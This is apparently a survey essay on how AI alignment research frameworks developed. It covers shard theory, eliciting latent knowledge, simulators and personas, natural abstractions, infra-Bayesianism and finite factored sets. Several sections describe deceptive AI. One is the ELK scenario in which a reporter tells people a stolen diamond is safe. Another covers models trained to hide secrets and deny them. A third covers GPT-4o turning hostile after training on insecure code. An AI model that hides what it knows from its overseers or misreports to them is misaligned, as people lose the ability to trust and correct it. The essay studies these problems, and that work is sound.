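The maze experiment tested shard theory only weakly. The team could have found a single goal that the agent pursued everywhere, which would have counted against the theory. They found two competing pulls, as the theory would suggest. But the network may have learned some of each simply because nothing in training separated "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". The team also mostly studied a finished network, while shard theory's most distinctive claims are about how motivations form during training. The lecturer in Tokyo asked for this missing kind of test, wanting to know whether anyone could find the shards that formed while LLaMA was training.

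Steering depends on the theory even less. Adding the difference between two activations to a third works, when it works, because the network represents some concepts as directions in its activations, and someone who had never heard of shards could use the method. Shard theory inspired steering in the sense that the same people worked on the theory and then on the tool. The abstract of the team's academic paper on the maze work described several "context-dependent goals" and didn't use the word "shard".

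By 2025 editing activations had become an ordinary technique, and Arb Research's survey mentions it alongside prompting and further training as a way to change a model's character. The same survey lists Turner under a different idea, which is to prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the misbehaviour doesn't spread. Shard theory itself has been extended somewhat, mostly by its own proponents, but it has had only one weak test and little correction.

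### The diamond and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge has a much longer public record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans that lead to footage they like. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks just as good. To predict that footage, the predictor must have represented what happens to the diamond. The problem is how to train it to report what it has represented.

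The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into terms people use, while a *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. In the simple cases the person is right, so both give the same answers. When a theft is well hidden, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training data make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

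"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" analysed proposals as a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. The case only has to be possible. For example, suppose a camera's software has a hundred flaws, and a reporter is trained to answer questions about what the AI knows. The builder suggests having a person plan an attack through flaw 9 and then label the result. An observer who happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 would miss the attack, so a reporter that imitates this observer would be penalised. The breaker responds that the reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks all hundred flaws, which would avoid the penalty.

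Next the builder gives people AI assistants that teach them whatever science they lack. The breaker replies that finding facts by training a network may take much less computation than any process that also explains them, so with the same amount of computation the assistants could know less than the predictor. If people instead adopt the best available model of the world, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

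Each round produced a proposal and a stated reason why it fails, so this part of the field had something like the ratchet that Gavin missed. The three hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard.

### What 197 proposals added

The Alignment Research Center then paid other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far. In the first round, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people sent 30 proposals, and eight entrants shared $70,000. By the end, the organisers had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all, with no prize above $20,000.

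The center's summary of the results grouped about 90% of the entries into families and gave a counterexample for each. One family proposed penalising the reporter in training for abrupt changes of answer. In the example, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it. A human simulator would report a theft in the ninth attempt and none in the tenth, although the two are almost identical. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the list but completely changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

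The organisers found some perspectives and counterexamples that were new to them, but most entries explored approaches they had already considered. The organisers said they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The overlap is partly a sign of wasted effort, but it also suggests that Christiano and colleagues had stated the problem clearly enough for strangers to start work on it, which the critics say forum frameworks rarely allow.

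The center itself turned to mathematics. People often estimate how likely a combination of events is by assuming the events are unrelated until they find a connection. The center published a paper on making this habit rigorous, an open problem it called central to its approach. In principle, a rigorous version could help explain what a network does where nobody can prove anything about it. In May 2025 David Matolcsi described the obstacles to one part of this programme, which is to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour. His post has 42 points and no comments on LessWrong's *eliciting latent knowledge* tag page.

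### Finding knowledge without labels

Experimenters had already started on a less demanding version of the problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) noted that Christiano and colleagues had framed the problem as a worst-case theoretical question. They said they would treat it as an empirical question that they could make progress on with current models.

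Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-no question such as whether cats are mammals. The researchers feed the model the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record its activations each time. They adjust the activations to remove the difference that comes merely from the words "Yes" and "No". A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Training only reduces

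$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \left[\min(p^+, p^-)\right]^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. Burns and colleagues thought few features inside a model other than truth would satisfy both.

Across ten sets of questions, and averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the wrong answers may have lowered the model's accuracy simply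 because they were unusual text, since correct ones had a similar effect.

The 2021 report already gave a reason for caution, which is that a sensible person's beliefs also give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. A human simulator would therefore satisfy the same two conditions as a direct translator, so the loss doesn't favor a probe that finds the truth over one that finds what a person would believe.

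### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Other researchers soon raised related objections on the Alignment Forum. Robert Huben suggested in December 2022 that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. Fabien Roger built several different probes that satisfied the loss and were also accurate. Scott Emmons noticed that a simpler method from the same paper, which ignores the consistency rule, worked 97% to 98% as well.

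Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, cited all three and proved the stronger claim that a probe can achieve a perfect score by detecting any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question, however irrelevant. If the feature is $h$ and the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the first term of the loss is $[h - h]^2 = 0$, and the second is also zero because one of the two outputs is always 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so the team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran experiments.

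In the first, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Depending on their starting point in training, many of the probes had learned to detect the word "Banana" perfectly. In the second, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In the third, Alice gave no opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. On questions about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, while the simpler methods mostly predicted the right one.

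Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probe in the second experiment might not have been tracking anyone's beliefs, since it could have done as well by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. This weakens the claim about simulated beliefs, but the probe failed to find the truth in either case, so the claim about the method is unaffected. Burns had suggested on the forum that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so that people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many, because predicting internet text rewards a model for keeping track of what different groups and famous people believe.

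This result corrected a method but left the original problem unsolved. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge (2024)* then tried to repair the method by sorting the activations into groups and adjusting each group separately, to remove prominent distractions such as the banana. This responds directly to the published criticism, but it gives no obvious way to separate a model's own beliefs from Alice's.

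### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit with its own project on the problem, ran a test closer to the 2021 proposal. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained each of eight models separately on twelve tasks, which produced 96 models. Each one answered correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and made systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 22 = 63.

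The team trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This is nearly the baseline strategy that Christiano and colleagues discussed, in which a reporter is trained on cases people can check and developers hope it stays honest on the rest. The training data was ambiguous in a similar way. On Alice's questions the correct answer and the model's own output agree, so a probe could learn to track either.

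Each probe's score is how often it ranks a correct statement above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe that reproduced Bob's errors averaged 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap different probes closed.

| Probe | What it learned from | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with correct labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
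| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Burns's simpler method | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Burns's simpler method | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe closed 89% of the gap. The methods without labels did badly when used as their inventors intended (bottom two rows). Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest this may be because the name is the most prominent feature in a mixture of Alice's and Bob's questions.

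So the baseline strategy worked fairly well in a case where it could have failed. But the models were small, and the training that taught them Bob's mistakes also taught them Alice's correct answers, which probably made the truth easier to find. Mallen and colleagues also tried Christiano's 2022 suggestion of looking for signs that a model is working in an unusual way, without trying to find out what it knows. Their detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

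### Latent knowledge since 2025

Much of the newer work uses models that researchers have trained to hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some models to give hints about a secret word, some to obey a coded instruction, and some to assume the user was a particular gender. All of them denied it when asked. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with help from various techniques. The best techniques used only text. The researchers wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Methods that read activations helped less, though they beat simple baselines.

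Cywiński and colleagues called their problem "eliciting secret knowledge", and their introduction doesn't cite the 2021 report, but Arb Research lists them with Burns and Christiano in a single entry. Other recent papers make the connection explicitly. *Split Personality Training (2026)* names the 2021 report, Burns and Mallen as its predecessors, and trains a second personality inside the model to report what the first leaves out. *MechELK (2026)* combines several ways of reading activations and claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output is wrong or evasive.

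*Evaluation-Conditioned Training (2026)*, from August, comes closest to the original puzzle. It explains the direct translator and the human simulator much as Christiano and colleagues did. During training, the model is told how good its evaluator is, from weak to strong, and at deployment it is told that the evaluator is ideal. A breaker from 2021 would object that nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model still has to generalise from cases people can check and might learn to imitate a very careful person.

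Of the four frameworks, latent knowledge has the best claim to have built on itself, because people outside the center extended it and corrected one another in print. Christiano and colleagues made a claim about the worst case, so a method's success on today's models can't refute it, and a failure like the one with the bananas only illustrates it. The theorists and experimenters are therefore working on the same problem with different standards for solving it.

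The meaning of "eliciting latent knowledge" has also shifted. The Alignment Research Center used it for getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly. Mallen and colleagues use it for finding patterns in a model's activations that track the truth even when its output doesn't. Newcomers have to check which meaning a paper uses, but "direct translator" and "human simulator" still mean in 2026 what they meant in 2021.

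### Simulators and personas

The trick of having a model write the user's lines relies on the hypothesis that secrecy belongs to the assistant character and not to the model as a whole. In September 2022 the pseudonymous janus had published a more general version of this idea in a post titled "Simulators". "Simulators" argued that a model trained only to predict text learns to simulate whatever might have produced the text, including people with beliefs and aims. These simulated characters, or simulacra, may want things, but on this view asking what the model itself wants is a mistake, like asking what the laws of physics want.

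The best-documented influence of the "Simulators" post is on a 2023 paper about role play by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, later published in *Nature*. They cited the post and described chatbots as playing a part, which lets people discuss a chatbot's deceptions without assuming that anything behind the part intends to deceive. McDonell and Reynolds had been writing since 2021 about prompts as a way to choose which voice a model writes in, so the academic version of the idea didn't start with the post. Jacob Andreas of MIT argued in December 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the text they are continuing. That looks like parallel discovery, since anyone thinking about how to predict human writing might reach the same conclusion.

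The idea reached an experiment through the role-play paper. Farquhar and colleagues cited Shanahan when they argued that probes would not distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's, and they used a character called Alice to show it. Their reference list doesn't include the janus post, so someone tracing citations to the post alone would miss the connection.

Research on model personas grew quickly in 2025. Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. A team at OpenAI found internal features resembling personas that helped control this effect. Researchers at Anthropic computed "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy by taking the model's average activations when it showed the trait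 and subtracting its average activations when it didn't. Turner's team had used essentially the same arithmetic on the cheese, and the persona vectors draw more on that steering method than on shard theory.

It is harder to establish how much any of this owes to "Simulators." The post gave people words for saying that narrow training had brought out a different character, but it didn't specify which training would do so or how strongly. Arb Research is also cautious, making its case for studying personas conditional on whether training, prompting and edited activations all act on some structured space of personas. Its summary of mainstream alignment work, to which it assigns more than 500 people, lists the absence of simulated agents as one of that work's assumptions. So researchers can at least now name the concept as an assumption and reject it.

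People have extended the simulators framework more than they have corrected it. One notable extension, a 2023 forum post, argued that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. The original post described models trained only on prediction. Current assistants go through a great deal of further training, and researchers still disagree about whether such an assistant is a character that a simulator plays or has become something with aims of its own. The terms "persona" and "character" have also largely replaced "simulacrum".

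One of Ngo's readers dismissed persona explanations as unfalsifiable, which seems fair to the original post but less fair to the newer experiments. Researchers could test such explanations by checking whether a behaviour persists when the model switches characters. Cywiński and colleagues' models often revealed their secrets when writing as the user. But the researchers had trained these small models to keep secrets as an assistant, so the result is weak evidence about aims that a larger model might acquire without anyone intending it.

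## Frameworks that stayed mostly theoretical: natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets

Natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets have given experimenters much less to work with than the research on latent knowledge and personas, which included experiments that outsiders could repeat and criticise. The three frameworks consist mainly of definitions and theorems, so people build on them by proving more theorems, finding mistakes in the proofs or explaining them to others. Critics of forum theory can point out that few people do any of this, and defenders can reply that mathematics is slow and that a few competent people may be enough.

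### Minds that share concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds, including people and AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same concepts because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. In a box of gas, for example, nobody can predict how fast a particular particle will be moving a long time from now, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the prediction is useless. The temperature stays useful, so even a superintelligence would probably use it. Wentworth hopes that the concepts of trees and windows are a bit like temperature. If they are, AI systems will tend to have concepts that people recognise, and developers could look for them inside a network.

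Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the most developed version of the mathematics. Suppose Alice and Bob each look at the same two photographs of a bicycle. They make the same predictions about the photographs but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent is the bicycle's colour, and it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the colour, one photograph tells you nothing more about the other.
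- *Redundancy*: you can work out the colour from either photograph alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Bob's latent has to contain everything the two photographs share, including the colour. The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole first photograph as his latent, or the whole second one, since either satisfies mediation. Each choice can determine Alice's latent only if she can read it off that photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

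Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. If $\Lambda$ is any latent and $\Lambda'$ is a candidate for redundancy, then

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

The left side is how uncertain you remain about $\Lambda'$ once you know $\Lambda$. The terms on the right measure how badly mediation and the two halves of redundancy fail. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes whether the first batch was mostly heads. The flips are independent once you know the bias, so the first term is zero. She worked out the majority from the first batch, so the second is zero too. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, except when the bias is close to a half, so the third term is only 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Knowing the bias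 therefore leaves little uncertainty about the majority.

### What the 2023 review found

Much of this precision is recent. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed more than three years of Wentworth's posts, after checking their understanding with him. They divided his hypothesis into nine smaller claims and asked what supported each one.

They proved two of Wentworth's theorems in full. He had published fairly detailed proof sketches about a year and a half earlier, but nobody had since written out complete proofs. One of the two, the Telephone Theorem, is about information passed along a chain, as in the children's game. The amount of information about the start can never rise from one link to the next, so it eventually settles at some level, and far along the chain neighbouring links carry almost the same information about the start.

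Wentworth had cited this theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly small summary. The reviewers pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the summary's size and also holds for a chain that passes on everything perfectly. The second theorem concerned the mathematical form of certain probability distributions. Wentworth told them that his proof connecting it to natural abstractions had failed, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the connection was false.

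Other claims, about redundant information, were too loose to judge. They had only rough arguments behind them, and how much information counted as redundant depended on how one described the system. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Each particle's position then gives some information about the other's. If you instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, that shared information can disappear, even though the particles haven't changed.

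The theorems also assumed infinite distances, so they kept only information that survives that far, which excludes most everyday concepts. How fast a gear turns, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The mathematics also ignored how a mind stores information. If two minds held the same information, one in plain form and the other scrambled beyond any feasible decoding, the theory would count their concepts as the same.

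The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had seemed optimistic about running some soon. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had hoped the theory would work, separately reached a similar verdict. He had questioned Wentworth throughout a delayed journey of about 36 hours and concluded that the theorem he was shown applied only to infinitely many variables. He objected that real things, such as windows, are finite in number.

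### Wentworth's answer, and what changed

Wentworth accepted most of the review's technical points. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" about the size of the summaries. He agreed that infinite limits and the storage of concepts were gaps, and said he had been working on both for a month or two. But he disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physics is local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into neighbouring patches. One of the reviewers wasn't convinced, since physicists find the centre of mass a reasonable description.

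They also disagreed about rigour. Wentworth thought it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalism, and that academics add rigour partly to make their work easy to defend. The reviewer agreed about academics but thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

The 2025 paper fixes some of these problems. Its proofs are complete, and its theorems cover two ordinary observations with stated error bounds. It deals with the choice of variables by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on how to split up what they observe. It doesn't claim that natural latents are small. The storage problem remains, since "Bob's latent determines Alice's" can be true even if nobody could carry out the translation.

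It is hard to credit the review with the improvements, because Wentworth had already begun on the finite case, but it did produce the first full proofs and a much clearer list of claims. One of the reviewers later called the post a good summary and critique but wasn't sure how useful it had been. This reviewer had the impression that people now discussed natural abstractions much less, which left fewer newcomers for the review to help.

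The founders themselves identified another weakness: the theorem depends heavily on Alice and Bob making the same predictions. Suppose Alice thinks two million-bit messages are almost certainly identical but allows a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance that they are unrelated, while Bob is sure they are unrelated. By one standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty.

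### A theorem that lasted two months

In August 2025, johnswentworth (Wentworth's username) and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed a result about cleaning up an imperfect latent. Under the theorem, if a latent can be recovered with error $\epsilon$ from either of two observations, then a new version sampled using only the second observation has error at most $9\epsilon$. The proof shrank every error by mixing in a blank value, then treated the tiny errors as ordinary distances and added up three short steps.

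Jeremy Gillen commented that he was suspicious of the shrinking step, which "feels like magic". In October he and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false. The measure of error depends on the ratio between two probabilities, and shrinking both by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio can therefore be large even when the error is small, and then the errors don't behave like distances. Later calculations suggested that the bound would fail with any larger constant. By then a second theorem, with nearly twice the karma, relied on the first.

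Lorell published a replacement at the end of October, using a different measure of error. The new version's errors are at most five times the sum of the old ones. He thanked Gillen and Harwood, and wrote that he and Wentworth weren't sure whether to switch the rest of the theory to the new measure. One commenter had a language model write code to search for counterexamples and found none, but said they hadn't read the code.

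Outsiders read a proof closely enough to find a mistake in it, and the authors repaired it in public, which is how the forum's founders hoped it would work. The mistake is also a reason to be careful with the rest of the theory, since the two people who know the theory best had missed it.

### How many people, and what evidence

In 2022, Thomas and Eli estimated the effort on Wentworth's line of work at about two full-time people. Wentworth was mentoring Thomas in a training programme at the time, so Thomas was probably well informed. The *Natural abstractions* entry on the website of Arb Research's 2025 survey gives a range of one to ten. That range is too wide to show growth, and Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

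Some work by others does take up Wentworth's ideas. A LessWrong post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, proves the central theorem again in more compact notation, as an exercise and in the hope of helping other readers. Sam Eisenstat, who comes from the same small circle of theorists, has developed condensation, a theory of concepts based on how a mind could store information so that it can find what it needs efficiently. It addresses Wentworth's question in a different way.

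Other people have criticised the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* came out of conversations at an agent foundations fellowship. Its author had essentially finished it before learning of an earlier post that covered much of the same ground, and published it anyway because the angle was slightly different. In a related exchange, a sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, if not examples of systems that haven't converged. That question deserves a clear answer, because everyone can agree that some systems share some concepts, and the interesting claim is about which systems share which concepts.

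Experiments on neural networks give mixed evidence for the general claim. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks increasingly represent the same things in similar ways, and Wentworth and Lorell cite this work. But Chan, one of the 2023 reviewers, had worked on an experiment in which small networks learned different solutions to the same mathematical task, even when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order. Wentworth has reported that his attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells, "basically did not work", while one on an image-generating network worked quite well. As of the 2023 review he had written up neither. Critics should ask for an experiment that tests whether networks represent natural latents in particular, since none of these does.

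Some concepts may not fit the definition. One reader asked about the number three. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, you can't tell from any single object that there are three, so "three" isn't redundant across the objects. Another reader thought the theory needed to engage with the mathematics of learning, since a claim that all minds learn the same concepts should address what minds can learn.

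### When no hypothesis is true

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor introduced in a series of Alignment Forum posts beginning in August 2020. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. The standard guarantees that it will eventually do well depend on one of those hypotheses being true. For an agent in the real world, that is almost certainly not the case, because the world is much bigger than the agent and contains both the agent itself and people trying to predict what the agent will do.

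Kosoy and Diffractor let a hypothesis leave things out. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for everything, but theirs is a whole set of probability distributions, which can agree about some things and differ wildly about others. The agent picks the plan whose worst result across the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in C}\;E_{\mu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\pi$ is a plan, $C$ the set of distributions and $U$ the payoff.

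Suppose an agent bets on a sequence of 100 digits, each 0 or 1. It gains a point for a right guess, loses one for a wrong guess and can pass. The digits in even positions are all 1, and a process too complicated for the agent to model chooses the rest. A Bayesian agent whose only hypotheses are "all ones" and "fair coin flips" rejects "all ones" as soon as it sees a zero. It then treats every digit as a coin flip and misses the easy points in the even positions. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "the even positions are ones", which leaves the others unspecified. It bets on the even positions, passes on the odd ones, and is sure of 50 points.

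A Bayesian could add the hypothesis "ones in even positions, fair coin flips in odd ones", but it would then have a belief about the odd digits. If someone who knows those digits offers it 1.1 points for each right guess against a loss of 1 for each wrong one, it will take the bet and could lose every time. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the bet, but it would also refuse if the odd digits really were fair coin flips, when the bet would be favorable on average.

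Economists and statisticians already knew much of this. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for choosing the plan with the best worst case. Learning is awkward because an agent that simply updates each distribution in its set on new evidence may abandon a plan it was right to make. Kosoy and Diffractor attach a number to each distribution to record what the agent could have gained in situations that didn't arise. Keeping that number in the calculation makes the agent stick to its original plan. It also helps with puzzles in which someone rewards or punishes the agent for what it would have done in a different situation.

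### The few people who understand it

The theory is hard to learn. David Matolcsi, who studied it for several months in a training programme, wrote in 2023 that, according to Kosoy, only three people fully understood the original posts. Perhaps ten people have published something substantial about it, and several of them worked with Kosoy. Jan Kirchner wrote an elementary introduction, and Brittany Gelb has since written a longer one for readers without the background.

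Matolcsi's review was mostly critical, and one objection shows how criticism can work in so small a group. Kosoy had extended the theory to agents that care about which computations the universe runs. In that version, an agent can never prefer that a computation not happen, so it can't regard any experience, however terrible, as worse than none. Kosoy had noted this odd consequence herself, but Matolcsi argued that it followed naturally from the framework's basic assumptions and was a serious problem. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory designed to avoid it. This exchange included most of what the critics say never happens.

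Infra-Bayesianism has also moved closer to academic mathematics and now builds on other people's results. In 2025 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published a paper that takes an existing theory of how fast an agent can learn to make good decisions and extends it to sets of distributions. There is little sign so far that academic learning theorists are building on infra-Bayesianism. Nobody has used it to make an existing AI system safer either, but Kosoy would not expect that yet, since she plans to understand learning agents mathematically before designing one.

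### Working out what came first

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at MIRI, published finite factored sets in 2021. He wanted to use statistics alone to infer which of two things came first. The usual approach to cause and effect, associated with Judea Pearl, starts with a list of variables and draws arrows between them. If all you know is that two variables are correlated, you can't use that approach to determine which way the arrow points. Garrabrant considered every way of dividing up the possible outcomes, instead of taking the list of variables as given.

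Suppose that on 80 days out of 100 a supervisor radios a warehouse robot to turn left, and on the other 20 to turn right. Interference garbles one message in ten, which makes the robot turn the wrong way.

| | Robot turns left | Robot turns right |
|---|---|---|
| **Message was "left"** | 72 days | 8 days |
| **Message was "right"** | 2 days | 18 days |

If you have these four numbers but have lost the labels for message and turn, you can still divide the outcomes in half in three ways, which correspond to the message, the turn and whether the two match. A *factorisation* is a set of divisions such that choosing one part from each picks out exactly one outcome. Four outcomes have only four factorisations: message and turn, turn and match, message and match, or a single division that puts each outcome in its own part.

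Garrabrant treats the divisions in a factorisation as independent sources of the outcome. Message and turn can't be the sources, because they are strongly correlated. Turn and match can't be either, because the robot and the message disagree on 2 of the 74 days when the robot turns left and on 8 of the 26 when it turns right. Message and match do fit, because the disagreement rate is exactly 10% for either message. The single division fits any numbers, but it would make the exact 10% a coincidence, and Garrabrant assumes there are no such coincidences. So the message and the interference are the sources. The turn depends on both and the message on only one, so by Garrabrant's definition the message comes before the turn.

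The rule about coincidences matters because if the supervisor had said "left" on exactly half the days, the turn would also have been independent of the match, and we couldn't have told from the numbers which came first. Real data will also seldom have independences as exact as those in the table.

The trick was also not entirely new. Around 2010 the statistician Jonas Peters, with Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, published a method for finding the direction of cause between two discrete variables by checking which one is independent of the noise. For this robot, their method gives the same answer for the same reason. Garrabrant's framework is more general because nobody has to say beforehand what counts as noise.

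Other people explained the framework and then helped extend it. Magdalena Wache wrote an illustrated introduction. In 2024 she, Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Lang, Eisenstat and the computer scientist Holger Dell published a paper on factored space models. The paper presents these models as an alternative to causal diagrams, which work badly when some variables are exact functions of others, as the average speed of a gas's particles is a function of their individual speeds. The framework therefore no longer depended on Garrabrant alone, but its use by people with no connection to him would be stronger evidence of uptake.

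The natural abstractions entry lists this paper among that field's outputs. Lang had reviewed Wentworth's theory the year before, and Eisenstat was working on condensation. So some of the work on these subjects builds on earlier work because a few mathematicians move between frameworks, and someone who read only one framework's posts would miss this.

### Does mathematics help?

Mathematics makes some disagreements much easier to end. Once Gillen and Harwood found a single counterexample, everyone accepted that the theorem was false. By contrast, Turner and Greenblatt argued about how much of the case for AI risk depends on the word "reward" and didn't settle it. Precise prose can help too. The puzzle about the diamond in the vault began in ordinary prose, but it was precise enough for strangers to propose solutions and for others to break them.

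The drawback is that few people can take part. The Telephone Theorem went a year and a half without a complete proof, and the flaw in the 2025 theorem would probably have lasted much longer if Gillen hadn't been following the work. Shard theory and simulators had no theorems, but people could use their main ideas after an hour's reading, and more people did.

Proofs also don't show that the mathematics applies to the world. Wentworth mistakenly read a claim about small summaries into the Telephone Theorem. Whether the mathematics applies is in question for all three frameworks, and their developers mostly argue that it does in ordinary prose. As Wentworth has often said, experiments are needed to find out whether real minds' concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy.

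Definitions in these frameworks also change faster than the posts that introduced them are updated. When a reader working through the older material on natural latents asked about the "standard form", one of the developers replied that they had largely stopped using it and recommended ignoring it. They had also changed which version of the redundancy condition they usually looked for. The 2025 paper spares newcomers some of this by starting from the beginning, but those who want the later results still have to read the comments to find out which ones still held after October.

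## Whether definitions converge: goal-directedness, optimization and corrigibility

Wentworth and Lorell could drop an old definition of a natural latent fairly easily, since few people had learned it. Changing what people mean by "optimization", "goal-directedness" or "corrigibility" is much harder, because most arguments about dangerous AI use at least one of these words. Theorists have been defining all three for years, and a newcomer mainly needs to know whether each new definition fixed problems in the previous one or started afresh.

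### Optimization as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way of counting them. You count the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, and work out how unlikely it would be to land among them by chance:

$$\text{optimization in bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

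Hitting the single best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes is worth 10 bits, and landing anywhere in the best eight is worth 7.

Any event would score highly on a ranking invented to fit it, so Yudkowsky added the condition that talking about optimization must predict events better than a description that leaves it out. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads predicts nothing more than saying that it always does.

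Commenters under *Measuring Optimization Power* gave cases in which the score from Yudkowsky's measure doesn't match how hard a task seems. One example was to produce ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits are the same. Only two sequences qualify, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Many more sequences would play as a pleasant song, so the song scores fewer bits even though it is harder to write. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who can already see the short program. Several others complained that the measure ignores how much time or computation the search took. In May 2012 *How to measure optimisation power* asked whether there was an agreed measure yet, and one reply said that Yudkowsky's seemed to have little practical use.

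Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, found more awkward cases in 2018. A bottle cap seems to hit a small target because it keeps water inside a bottle when the water could be in vastly more places outside it. A person's liver might count as optimizing their bank balance because it helps them earn money.

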